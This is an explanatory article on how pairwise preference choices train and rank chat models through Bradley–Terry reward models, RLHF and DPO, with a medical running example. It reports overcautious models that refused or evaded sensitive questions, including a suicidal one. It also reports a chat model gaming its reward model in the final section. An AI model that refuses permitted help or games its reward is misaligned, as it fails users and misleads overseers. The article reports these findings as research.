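# Pairwise Preference Comparisons in Training Chat Models to Be Helpful and Harmless, and Their Use with Medical Experts

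## What a pairwise comparison is and why it is used

In a pairwise comparison, a person looks at two items and picks one. For chat models (programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that answer written messages), the items are two answers to the same prompt, and the person is called a rater. Some raters are researchers or doctors, but many are crowdworkers, who take on the task through an online marketplace and need no expertise in the subject. Developers collect tens of thousands of these choices. They use them to rank finished models by how often raters choose each one's answers, and to train new models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model toward answers that score highly on a learned measure of human preference.

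### One prompt, two answers

Suppose someone writes to a chat model: "I'm on warfarin and my back has been killing me since Sunday. Can I take ibuprofen?" Warfarin slows blood clotting, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding. Answer A is friendly and thorough, but it doesn't mention the warfarin. It says yes, gives the usual dose, recommends taking the tablets with food, and adds two stretches and a tip about heat. Answer B is two blunt sentences that warn about the bleeding risk and advise the user to ask a pharmacist about paracetamol (acetaminophen).

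A developer could ask a rater for an absolute rating of each of these answers, which is a score on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5, given without comparing the answer to another. In a comparison, the developer instead asks which of the two is better. The developer could also give the rater a rubric, a written list of criteria, and ask which ones each answer meets. The criteria might include naming the bleeding risk, offering an alternative, and telling the user when to see a doctor.

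The rubric covers A's omission if its writer thought of drug interactions. An absolute rating reflects the omission if the rater notices it, but the developer still has to work out what that rater means by a 2. The comparison needs neither the list nor the scale, but it depends just as much on the rater noticing the omission, and a rater who knows nothing about warfarin could easily pick A.

### The case for comparing

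Pairwise comparisons are appealing largely because nobody has to write down what a good answer is. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) expected human feedback to have its largest advantage where people's intuitions are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) trace the approach to the same observation, that people can often recognize a good output even for tasks where a formula for "good" is extremely hard to construct.

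Scores on a scale also depend on how strict the rater is, so a strict rater's 3 may mean the same as a lenient rater's 4. A rater's steady tendency to score everything higher or lower than other people do is called a rater offset. If the offset applies equally to both answers, it doesn't affect which one the rater chooses.

People may also find it easier to choose between two items than to score each one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to compare short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They said they used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them, but they reported this from experience and did not measure it. They did test whether a program learns better from comparisons or scores, using a computer that knew the true scores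 in place of the human. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varied a great deal, but neither kind of feedback was consistently better on the Atari games. Whether doctors agree more when they compare than when they score would have to be tested separately.

### From handwriting to chat models

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to get measurements from pairwise choices alone. He had in mind qualities that no instrument can measure, such as the excellence of handwriting specimens or children's drawings. An observer who compares the same two specimens several times will not always prefer the same one. Thurstone explained this by assuming that the observer's impressions of each specimen vary around a typical one. The closer two specimens are in quality, the more these impressions overlap and the more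 often the observer's choice changes, so how often each one is chosen indicates how far apart they are. In the simplest version of his law, where impressions of every specimen vary equally, a specimen that is chosen 76% of the time is about one standard deviation of those impressions above the other.

The resulting scale has no natural zero, so Thurstone picked one specimen as the origin. Much later, in *The Measurement of Value*, he called the unit "frankly subjective" but pointed out that the method still allows formal checks of internal consistency.

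Thurstone also described two ways in which seeing items together can affect the judgment. An observer in a generous mood sees a little more merit in both specimens, which tends not to change the choice. But an unusually fine specimen can make the other look worse than it would alone, which exaggerates the difference between them. He thought this contrast effect was slight for complicated material such as handwriting, but that may not hold for a long, polished answer shown next to a two-sentence one.

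The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry developed the method further in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recalled that he became interested through taste testing, where no natural measuring scale exists and tasters tire if they have to judge many samples at once. In one of the 1952 examples, two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three different diets, each judging every pair of diets five times. Their pooled choices gave the diets 8, 12 and 10 wins, which makes the diets look roughly equal. These totals hid almost all of the disagreement between the judges. The first chose pork from diet one in 1 of its 10 comparisons, while the second chose it in 7 of 10.

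### The Bradley–Terry formula

Bradley and Terry gave each item a score $s$ and let the chance that one item beats another depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, A has a 73% chance of winning. A statistician finds the scores by looking for the set that makes the recorded choices most probable. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the formula to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in the 1920s, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently. Thurstone's law leads to the same kind of formula, with a normal curve instead of the exponential, and the two usually give very similar results in practice.

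Two properties of the formula matter whenever developers use it. First, adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so the scores show only how answers compare with one another, not whether any of them is good enough. Second, odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B with odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 2 to 1, then A must beat C with odds of 6 to 1. This assumes that all the answers can be placed on a single scale of quality.

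Real preferences may not behave this way. Bradley found that the model usually fitted his data on food and consumer products well. When it fitted poorly, one or more items often had a characteristic that the others lacked, which may have swayed judgments whenever those items came up. A bleeding warning that appears in only one of several answers to the ibuprofen question could have the same effect, at least on raters who know why it matters.

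### From video clips to text

Christiano and colleagues brought the formula to modern machine learning. Their raters watched two clips of a program's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, declared a tie or skipped the pair if they couldn't compare them. The researchers then trained a second program, usually called a reward model (Anthropic's 2022 paper calls it a preference model), to score each clip, using the Bradley–Terry formula to connect scores to choices. They also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. They trained the first program to get high scores and sent new clips of its behavior to the raters. With 900 choices, made in less than an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behavior for which they had no hand-written reward.

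Three years later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same method to writing. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), they collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on them and then trained a language model to produce summaries with high scores. In 61% of cases, raters preferred this model's summaries to those written by the people who wrote the posts. A model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, was preferred in 43% of cases. Comparisons let raters reward summaries better than any in the training set, whereas imitation could at best have matched the people who wrote the examples. Models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, which explained some of the gain, but the preference for the team's largest model held up after a correction for length.

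The main purpose of a summary is to convey what the post contains. An answer in an open conversation can be good in one respect and dangerous in another, which makes it harder to judge which of two answers is better.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

The usual terms come from Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) ranks this framework among the most prominent and influential. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt to do the task or answer the question, as concisely as it can. It asks for details it needs and redirects requests that rest on a misunderstanding. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory content, refuses to assist in dangerous acts, and takes care when its advice is sensitive or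 could have serious consequences. Askell and colleagues added that what people consider harmful depends on their culture, on who is asking, and on when. An honest assistant gives accurate information and a fair indication of how certain it is. The 2022 training work focused on helpfulness and harmlessness, partly because its researchers expected methods other than human feedback to work better for honesty.

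Askell and colleagues considered defining every failure to help as a harm, which would merge the two aims. They kept the aims separate because people find it easier to tell active harm from a benefit withheld. That distinction is harder to draw in medicine. Answer A recommends a dose of ibuprofen but omits a warning, so a rater could count the fault as either an active harm or a withheld benefit.

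The aims can conflict. A nurse or a worried parent who asks how much of a common painkiller would be fatal may need the number, and the most helpful answer states it plainly. The same answer could kill a user in a suicidal crisis, and the model often can't tell who is asking. Askell and colleagues separated conflicts within one person's interests, such as an honest answer that hurts, from conflicts between people, such as when one person wants help building a bomb to use on others. They argued that the first kind is superficial, since a full account of the person's interests would settle it. Conflicts between people remain, because no assistant can serve both the bomber and the victims.

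Bai and colleagues found the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness in their data. They collected a separate set of choices for each aim, and a reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. Reward models trained on both sets learned to handle both.

### Raw agreement, kappa and the intraclass correlation

The pork judges showed that two raters can look at the same items and want different things. Three statistics describe how much raters agree. To illustrate them, suppose two doctors each read the same ten answers, decide whether each answer is safe to send to a patient, and score its quality from 1 to 5.

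| Answer | Doctor 1: safe? | Doctor 2: safe? | Doctor 1: score | Doctor 2: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | yes | yes | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | yes | yes | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | yes | no | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | yes | yes | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | no | yes | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | yes | yes | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | no | no | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | yes | yes | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | no | no | 2 | 1 |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. The doctors agree about safety on eight answers out of ten, so their raw agreement is 80%.

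Some of that would happen by luck. The statistician Jacob Cohen pointed out, as McHugh recounts, that raters who don't know the right answer and merely guess will still match some of the time. Each doctor says "yes" to 70% of the answers. If they handed out their labels at random in those proportions, they would both say "yes" 49% of the time and both say "no" 9% of the time, which makes 58% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible beyond chance:

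$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. Suppose each doctor had called only one of the ten answers unsafe, and they had picked different ones. Raw agreement would still be 80%, but chance alone would yield 82%, so kappa would fall to −0.11. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters checked extracts from medical records. One checklist item had 97% agreement but a kappa of just 0.027 (in a version of the statistic for more than two raters), because nearly all the labels were the same. Both figures are correct, but when faults are serious and rare, as unsafe medical answers ought to be, high raw agreement may mean only that the raters agree about the easy cases.

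Comparisons are less affected by this because a developer can shuffle which answer appears on the left. Each side is then chosen about half the time, so chance agreement is 50%. Stiennon and colleagues reported that their raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, which would correspond to a kappa of about 0.54.

Requiring identical scores is too strict a test of agreement. Doctor 2 scores every answer one point lower than Doctor 1, so their scores never match, even though they put the ten answers in the same order. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the answers, rather than from differences between raters or error. Some versions of the ICC ignore constant offsets between raters, but this one counts them as disagreement. In the table, the variance is 1.79 between answers and 0.5 between doctors,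 with no residual error, so the ICC is 1.79 / 2.29, or 0.78.

If Doctor 2 now swaps two scores, giving answer 6 a 4 and answer 9 a 1, the average gap between the doctors is still exactly one point, but the ICC drops to 0.36. This is case-specific disagreement, meaning that the doctors differ about particular answers in a way that a constant offset doesn't explain. A pairwise comparison would cancel the one-point offset, but the doctors would still choose differently between answers 6 and 9.

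Real experts can do worse than that. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists use a shared rubric to score 360 chatbot answers to mental health prompts. Their agreement (ICC) ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the criteria, below the customary minimum of 0.40, and they disagreed most about the answers on suicide and self-harm.

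## Writing the question and choosing the raters

The psychiatrists disagreed even though they shared a rubric. Anthropic gave its crowdworkers no rubric and no official definition of "helpful" or "harmful", the two most important words in their task. Bai and colleagues described their 2022 procedure in more detail than most developers have described theirs since, and Anthropic released the resulting data.

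### The question

A crowdworker typed a message, read two answers and chose one, and the conversation continued from that answer. The two answers could come from the same model or from different models. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

The task had two versions. In the helpfulness version, crowdworkers asked for help with anything that needs only text, such as editing a document or talking over a plan, and chose the "more helpful and honest" answer. In the other version, called red teaming, they deliberately tried to get the model to produce harmful answers, such as abusive language or help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful answer. For training, the other answer counted as the better one.

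Because the raters wrote their own messages, they knew what they had meant. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it instead took most of its prompts from customers who were trying out its models (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The raters had to guess what each customer wanted, and the researchers acknowledged that some guesses would be wrong. But customers' prompts show what people really ask. A crowdworker who makes up a question about back pain has no prescription to mention, so a question like the one about warfarin and ibuprofen may never come up.

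Real prompts also raise a privacy problem. Citing leaked documents, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that people read ChatGPT users' messages to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of these messages contain sensitive personal information.

### Two undefined words

Bai and colleagues left the meanings of "helpful" and "harmful" open because they wanted to test a training method rather than define a good assistant. They also hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller, more intensively checked dataset.

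The researchers did give the raters a page of longer instructions, asking them to consider whether an answer was a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to help, of the kind a friend or an expert in the subject might make. On important or sensitive questions, the model was supposed to be humble and encourage the user to seek expert advice. A rater who followed these instructions would have had a reason to choose the blunt answer about ibuprofen, which refers the user to a pharmacist, even without knowing anything about warfarin.

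The instructions on facts had less effect. Bai and colleagues told raters that "lying isn't helpful", asked them to check specific claims, and warned them that the model had no internet access and often made up web addresses. Raters still often preferred answers with links that didn't work. The researchers wrote that they hadn't expected much fact-checking, and that a dead link is probably one of the easiest lies to expose. Raters who don't test links are also unlikely to look up drug interactions when they compare medical answers.

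Ouyang and colleagues gave their raters written definitions. Under these definitions, for example, a harmless answer gives no bad real-world advice. At first the raters also had to mark whether each answer was "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped this label because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the answer. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether an answer contains violent content or denigrates a protected group.

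They also told raters how to choose when helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness. In the final evaluation, a more truthful and harmless answer usually beat a more helpful one. The more helpful answer could win only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medical advice. Under this rule, the warning about ibuprofen should win if the rater recognizes the danger. The earlier instructions for labeling training data, however, had put helpfulness first, because the opposite order would have forced the researchers to decide when a model should refuse. The same two answers could therefore get opposite labels at different stages of the project.

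*RLHF Deciphered*, a 2024 review of RLHF, warns that vague instructions lead to poor feedback and can also introduce a systematic bias, which the model then learns. But detailed instructions make the choices reflect the developer's opinions more and the raters' less. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), researchers wanted the raters' own opinions, so they asked 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to ignore any outside standard and choose what they personally preferred. That makes sense for conversations about values, which the study was about, but less sense when raters are comparing medical answers and one of them could cause a hemorrhage.

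### Choosing raters by their writing

Bai and colleagues began with US-based workers on MTurk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, who held the site's "Masters" qualification. They also tried the general and international pools, but spot-checks suggested the quality was considerably lower. They did not study this systematically.

About 20 prolific workers supplied roughly 80% of the data in this first round. The researchers read these workers' conversations and kept those whose writing was sophisticated and varied. They didn't select anyone for the quality of their choices. After adding people from Upwork, where clients can pay by the hour, they had about 30 "select" workers, roughly half from MTurk and half from Upwork. A larger pool of MTurk workers mostly did red teaming.

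MTurk paid its workers by the task, which rewarded speed, and they made 80–85% of the select group's comparisons in a typical week. Much of the data therefore came from a few dozen people, and the fastest had the most influence on it. Of the 28 select workers who answered a survey, 20 had at least a college degree and 19 were white. The survey results include no information on medical training.

Bai and colleagues reasoned that people who write well and start interesting conversations probably also judge answers well. They called this a conjecture and didn't test it. Researchers usually check raters by labeling a small set of examples themselves, mixing these into the raters' work and seeing who gets them right. Bai and colleagues found this hard to do with open conversations. They had crowdworkers review one another's choices, but people who brought up difficult subjects tended to get lower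 agreement, because the answers they had to choose between were harder to tell apart. Filtering by agreement could have removed some of the most valuable raters. This is a reasonable objection to such filtering, but it doesn't show that choosing raters by their writing works better. The researchers later found that their own choices matched the crowdworkers' only about 63% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues did test candidates' judgment. They hired about 40 contractors on the basis of four criteria:

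- how often the candidate agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive
- how often the candidate ranked answers as the researchers did
- how well the candidate answered sensitive prompts in writing
- which topics and cultural groups the candidate felt able to judge sensitive speech about

The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement on the first two and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the third. The screening didn't clearly make raters more consistent with one another. The screened raters agreed on about 73% of comparisons, while a second group, hired from the same companies without the test, agreed on about 77%. But the researchers also wanted people who would notice harmful content.

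Writing has become a weaker signal for choosing raters since 2022, because a rater can now have a chatbot write for them. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that several contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts lost their jobs for using AI tools.

### Which choices to keep

Anthropic's raters could show how strongly they preferred an answer by how far from the middle of a row of buttons they clicked. They were supposed to click near the middle if two answers were equally good or bad, especially if both had serious problems. Bai and colleagues then discarded the weakest preferences, included no ties, and weighted the rest equally. Rejecting an answer as dangerous therefore had no more influence than rejecting one as somewhat less clear.

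Good evidence supports dropping the weakest choices. For Meta's Llama 2 models, Touvron and colleagues (2023) had raters label each preference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Their reward model for safety predicted 94% of the choices in the strongest category of its own test set, but only 55% in the weakest, barely better than chance. The case for equal weights is weaker. Touvron and colleagues trained their reward models to score two answers further apart when the rater's preference was stronger, and this improved accuracy on helpfulness, especially for answers that were easy to tell apart.

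However, if raters follow the instructions, dropping weak choices also removes pairs in which both answers are seriously and equally bad, because these are rated near the middle. When such a pair stays in, one of its bad answers counts as a winner. Touvron and colleagues addressed this by collecting a separate safety label with each choice. In their safety data, both answers were safe in 47% of pairs, only the preferred answer was safe in 18%, and both were unsafe in 35%. The choices alone would not have shown that about a third of the winners were unsafe.

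They left out every pair in which the rater preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because they believed that people would also find the safer answer better. If a rater preferred the friendly answer about ibuprofen but labeled it unsafe and the other answer safe, the pair would be removed. This keeps unsafe preferred answers out of part of the training data, but the remaining data can't be used to check whether people do prefer safer answers, which someone would want to know in medicine.

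Developers can also show more than two answers at once. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI's raters picked the best of four. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank four to nine answers, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons for each prompt. Ranking is faster, but the comparisons aren't independent, since a rater who misreads one of nine answers can get eight comparisons wrong. Touvron and colleagues preferred pairs because they wanted as many different prompts as possible.

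### The data

Bai and colleagues collected comparisons in three stages, with better models at each stage.

| Stage | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | 22,000 | none |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

For the base set, raters talked to a language model trained to respond as if its prompt began with example conversations with a good assistant. The model had not yet been trained on human choices.

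The second stage used rejection sampling, which improves answers without changing the model that writes them. The model wrote several candidate answers to the same message, usually 16, and a reward model trained on the base set scored them. The rater then chose between two high-scoring answers. Both were fairly good, so the choice gave information about finer differences in quality.

In the online stage, raters talked to models that Anthropic had already trained with RLHF. The researchers retrained these models about once a week for five weeks, using the raters' newest choices each time. They also let Upwork workers rewrite an answer, and recorded the rewrite as preferred to the original. These edits affected less than 10% of the online data.

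About 63% of the helpfulness comparisons came from the two later stages, while about 95% of the harmlessness comparisons came from the base model. For harmful requests, raters had few good answers to choose from.

### Why red-teaming conversations moved toward harm

The wording of the red-teaming question made this worse. Each conversation continued from the chosen answer, so helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went on, while red-teaming conversations tended to deteriorate because raters chose the more harmful answer. Bai and colleagues did this deliberately, because they were also studying how models fail and wanted raters to be able to trick the models as thoroughly as possible.

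It was a problem for training because, beyond the first exchange, the data rarely showed what a sophisticated answer to a harmful request looks like. The models learned what to avoid but not what to do instead, and the easiest way to score well was to say something like "I can't answer that." Earlier in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers would have preferred what they called a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the person out of it.

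They advised others who want to train harmless models to let raters choose the answer that moves the conversation in the better direction. When they tried this in early versions, some crowdworkers found it confusing to provoke harmful behavior while choosing the least harmful answer, and they made mistakes. The instructions would have to explain why raters should do both. Touvron and colleagues collected their safety data this way, asking raters to write adversarial prompts but prefer the safer answer.

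For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic trained its initial models on human choices about helpfulness only, then had an AI model judge harmlessness using a written list of principles.

### How later datasets were collected

There is now some evidence about whether a large, lightly checked dataset does as well as a small, carefully checked one. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), Wang, Dong and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia collected only about 10,000 pairs of answers but had at least three people rate each answer. Raters gave each answer absolute scores, on a five-point scale, for five qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Each rater scored both answers to a prompt one after the other, which kept some of the benefit of comparing them.

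A reward model trained on HelpSteer2's ratings picked the better answer in 88.8% of cases on a standard test. The same base model trained on Anthropic's 2022 data, which is more than ten times larger, did so in 73.9%. It also scored lower on the safety part of the test, 81.2% against 92.8%, although HelpSteer2 wasn't designed for safety. These results suggest that quantity and variety alone aren't enough, but they don't isolate the effect of the checking, because the answers in HelpSteer2 came from much better models.

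Wang and colleagues used about 1,000 raters and threw away roughly half of all the ratings in checking them. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after they clarified the guidelines and added reviews. Part of that increase was automatic, because they kept the three ratings that agreed best and removed raters who often disagreed with others.

Other teams have also discarded much of their data. For *MER 2026* (2026), raters compared descriptions of the emotions in 1,000 videos and could declare a tie, and the researchers kept only the 380 on which the raters reached a consensus. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), three doctoral students in computer science wrote criteria for each prompt before choosing an answer. The team discarded 23% of the items for invalid criteria and then 15% for conflicting choices. These filters produce cleaner labels, but they can also remove the hardest cases, such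 as medical questions on which two doctors may disagree because one has noticed something the other missed.

An alternative is to keep the disagreement. MultiPref, a dataset described in *ResponseRank* (2025), contains 10,461 pairs, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts with a graduate degree in a relevant field. All four chose separately for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and recorded how strong their preference was. Researchers can then see whether experts and crowdworkers choose differently, and on which of the three. Nvidia first published only average scores for HelpSteer2 but later added the individual ratings, which *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends for preference data in general.

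Much less is known about what the largest developers do now. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, searched the public documents on six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, for details about raters, instructions, filtering and the amount of data. Most of what he found came from the early work on InstructGPT, Claude and Llama 2. Anthropic still mentioned hiring workers through outside platforms to select preferred answers, among other tasks. But in the documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4, he found no explanation of how the companies use human choices in training, or whether they still do. He thought secrecy might be one reason, and he also pointed to the growing use of AI-generated feedback and companies' shift in focus to new capabilities.

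Press reports suggest that some of the human work has moved from choosing answers to writing rubrics. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a former journalist who worked for Mercor, a company that sells training data. She and several hundred others wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made those answers ideal, and each task took hours. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform every week. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a similar workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

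Of the six model families that Chalkidis examined, only Claude's developer, Anthropic, had released its preference data. Researchers still use the 2022 comparisons. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) includes 115,396 of the helpfulness comparisons in its training data, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also relies on the Anthropic dataset.

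## Training and ranking models with the choices

Anthropic's 162,000 comparisons cover only the answers that crowdworkers saw. During RLHF, a chat model writes hundreds of thousands of new answers, far more than people could judge one by one, so the reward model scores them instead.

### From choices to scores

A reward model starts out as a language model. Bai and colleagues used models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). They trained each one on ordinary text, then on comparisons built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and finally on the crowdworkers' choices. The finished reward model takes a conversation that ends with an answer and outputs a single number that scores the answer.

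Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable under the Bradley–Terry formula. Each comparison has a cost, called the loss, which Askell and colleagues wrote in this form:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \ln\left(1 + e^{\,s_{\text{rejected}} - s_{\text{chosen}}}\right)$$

The loss is small when the reward model scores the chosen answer much higher than the other answer, and large when it scores the other answer higher.

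| A's lead over B in score | Predicted chance that the rater chooses A | Loss if the rater chose A | Loss if the rater chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Suppose many raters compare the two answers about ibuprofen, and three out of four pick the friendly answer A, which leaves out the warning. With a lead of 1 for A, the average loss is 0.56. It would be 0.69 with no lead and 0.80 with a lead of 3. The best lead is about 1.1, where the formula predicts exactly the 75% that the raters produced. (In Anthropic's data each pair had only one rater, so this averaging happens across many similar pairs.)

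A's lead in score therefore predicts how often raters will choose A, but not why. The one rater in four who chose B may have known about warfarin, but the loss treats that choice the same way as an accidental click.

Bai and colleagues checked these predictions on comparisons held out of training. A reward model trained only on helpfulness was very well calibrated, meaning answers with a lead of 1 did win about 73% of the time. A reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident, so the answers it favored won a little more often than predicted. Answers became harder to tell apart as they improved. The final reward model agreed with the rater in 74% of comparisons from the base stage, 70% from the rejection-sampling stage and 67% from the online stage.

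The researchers also tested whether the reward models had learned anything beyond the habits of their crowdworkers, using a separate set of comparisons that Anthropic had written to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The reward model chose the intended answer 86% of the time, compared with a reported average of 75% for people. But it made a few errors with great confidence, and all of them were failures of honesty. In the worst one, a user asked how US presidential elections work, and the reward model strongly favored a fluent, detailed answer containing mistakes over one in which the assistant admitted it didn't know and suggested a web search. The mistakes included giving the total number of electors as 270 (there are 538, and 270 is the number needed to win).

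Bai and colleagues pointed out that a person had written the bad answer, while the reward model had trained only on answers written by models, so the example may have been unusually hard. Still, like the ibuprofen answer, it was polished and contained an error that most readers would miss.

### From scores to a new chat model

In the reinforcement step, the chat model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their comparison data and another 369,000 written by a language model that was given about ten good examples. Training worked about equally well on both kinds.

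They subtracted a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\text{reward} = s - 0.001 \times D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $s$ is the reward model's score, and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the drift from the starting model. To calculate it, a researcher takes answers that the trained model writes, divides each answer's probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model, and averages the natural logarithms of these ratios. For an answer that has become 20 times as probable, the logarithm is about 3.0.

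The drift usually stayed below 100, so the penalty was less than a tenth of a unit of score. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be completely unnecessary. Other developers give it more weight because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on, and because a chat model trained without the penalty can end up giving nearly the same high-scoring answer every time.

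The researchers used the raw score as the reward. They wrote that there was no good reason for this apart from earlier practice, and that punishing bad answers more heavily might work better. With the raw score, improving a terrible answer from −3 to −2 increases the reward as much as improving a good answer from 2 to 3. A developer of a medical chatbot would probably care more about the first improvement.

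A later method does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the same goal, a high score minus a penalty for drift with weight $\beta$. For any set of scores, mathematicians already knew which model achieves this goal best: it multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{s/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues turned this around to calculate the scores from the probabilities. The rescaling factor depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when both answers respond to the same prompt, and the chosen answer's lead becomes

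$$s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}} = \beta\left[\ln\frac{p(\text{chosen})}{p_0(\text{chosen})} - \ln\frac{p(\text{rejected})}{p_0(\text{rejected})}\right]$$

where $p$ is an answer's probability under the model in training and $p_0$ its probability under the starting model. A developer can put this lead straight into the loss above and train the chat model on the comparisons directly. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled the chosen answer's probability and halved the rejected one's, the lead is 0.14 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, this method did at least as well as PPO at summarization and single-turn dialogue, and it was much simpler to run. It uses the same choices, though, and it relies on the same assumption that a single score explains them.

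### Two aims in one reward model

To measure how much helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each and varied the share of helpfulness data from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Models trained on only one aim scored far below 50% accuracy on the other.

A reward model that had learned nothing about harmlessness would get about half of the harmlessness comparisons right. The models trained only on helpfulness comparisons did worse because they had learned to prefer answers that do what the user asked. Those answers are usually better in helpfulness conversations, but when the user asks for a bank robbery plan, they are usually more harmful.

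Mixing the data largely solved this problem for the reward model. Bai and colleagues suggested that a model trained on both sets may first classify the request and then score the answer by the matching standard. Larger models handled both kinds of data better and depended less on the exact mixture. When harmlessness had ten times as much weight in the loss, accuracy on helpfulness dropped by 7.4% for the smallest model but only 1.5% for the largest. The conflict was fairly specific to these two aims. Adding comparisons of summaries to the training data did not reduce large reward models' performance on either task.

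The chat model was harder to balance, because refusing harmful requests is much easier to learn than helping. During an early training run, Bai and colleagues tracked its scores on red-teaming and helpfulness prompts separately. Its scores on red-teaming prompts rose to the very top of the range found in the harmlessness data, while its scores on helpfulness prompts stayed well within the normal range. The researchers concluded that they had trained the model too hard on harmlessness and probably not hard enough on helpfulness.

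More red-teaming data might not have helped, because a flat refusal already counted as the least harmful answer. The researchers partly corrected the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning.

Some of the published answers from the final model still look evasive. To the question "What should I do if I don't want to live anymore?", it replied, "I'm sorry, I don't understand the question. Can you clarify please?" The researchers generated 17 answers to each prompt and printed the one that their reward model ranked in the middle, so this was not an unusually bad sample. The same model gave sensible advice to someone who feared they had HIV. One example can't show that the harmlessness training caused the evasion. But the reply contains nothing harmful, so a rater looking for harmful content could easily approve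 it, even though it leaves a person in danger without help.

### When higher scores stop meaning better answers

The chat model learns to give whatever answers raise its score, including ones that the reward model scores too highly. Bai and colleagues tested for this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained chat models against one reward model and used the other only to check the results. The two sets of scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the scores from the reward model used in training became higher than those from the other, which suggests that the chat model had learned to give answers that only the first reward model overrated. Larger reward models were less prone to this problem.

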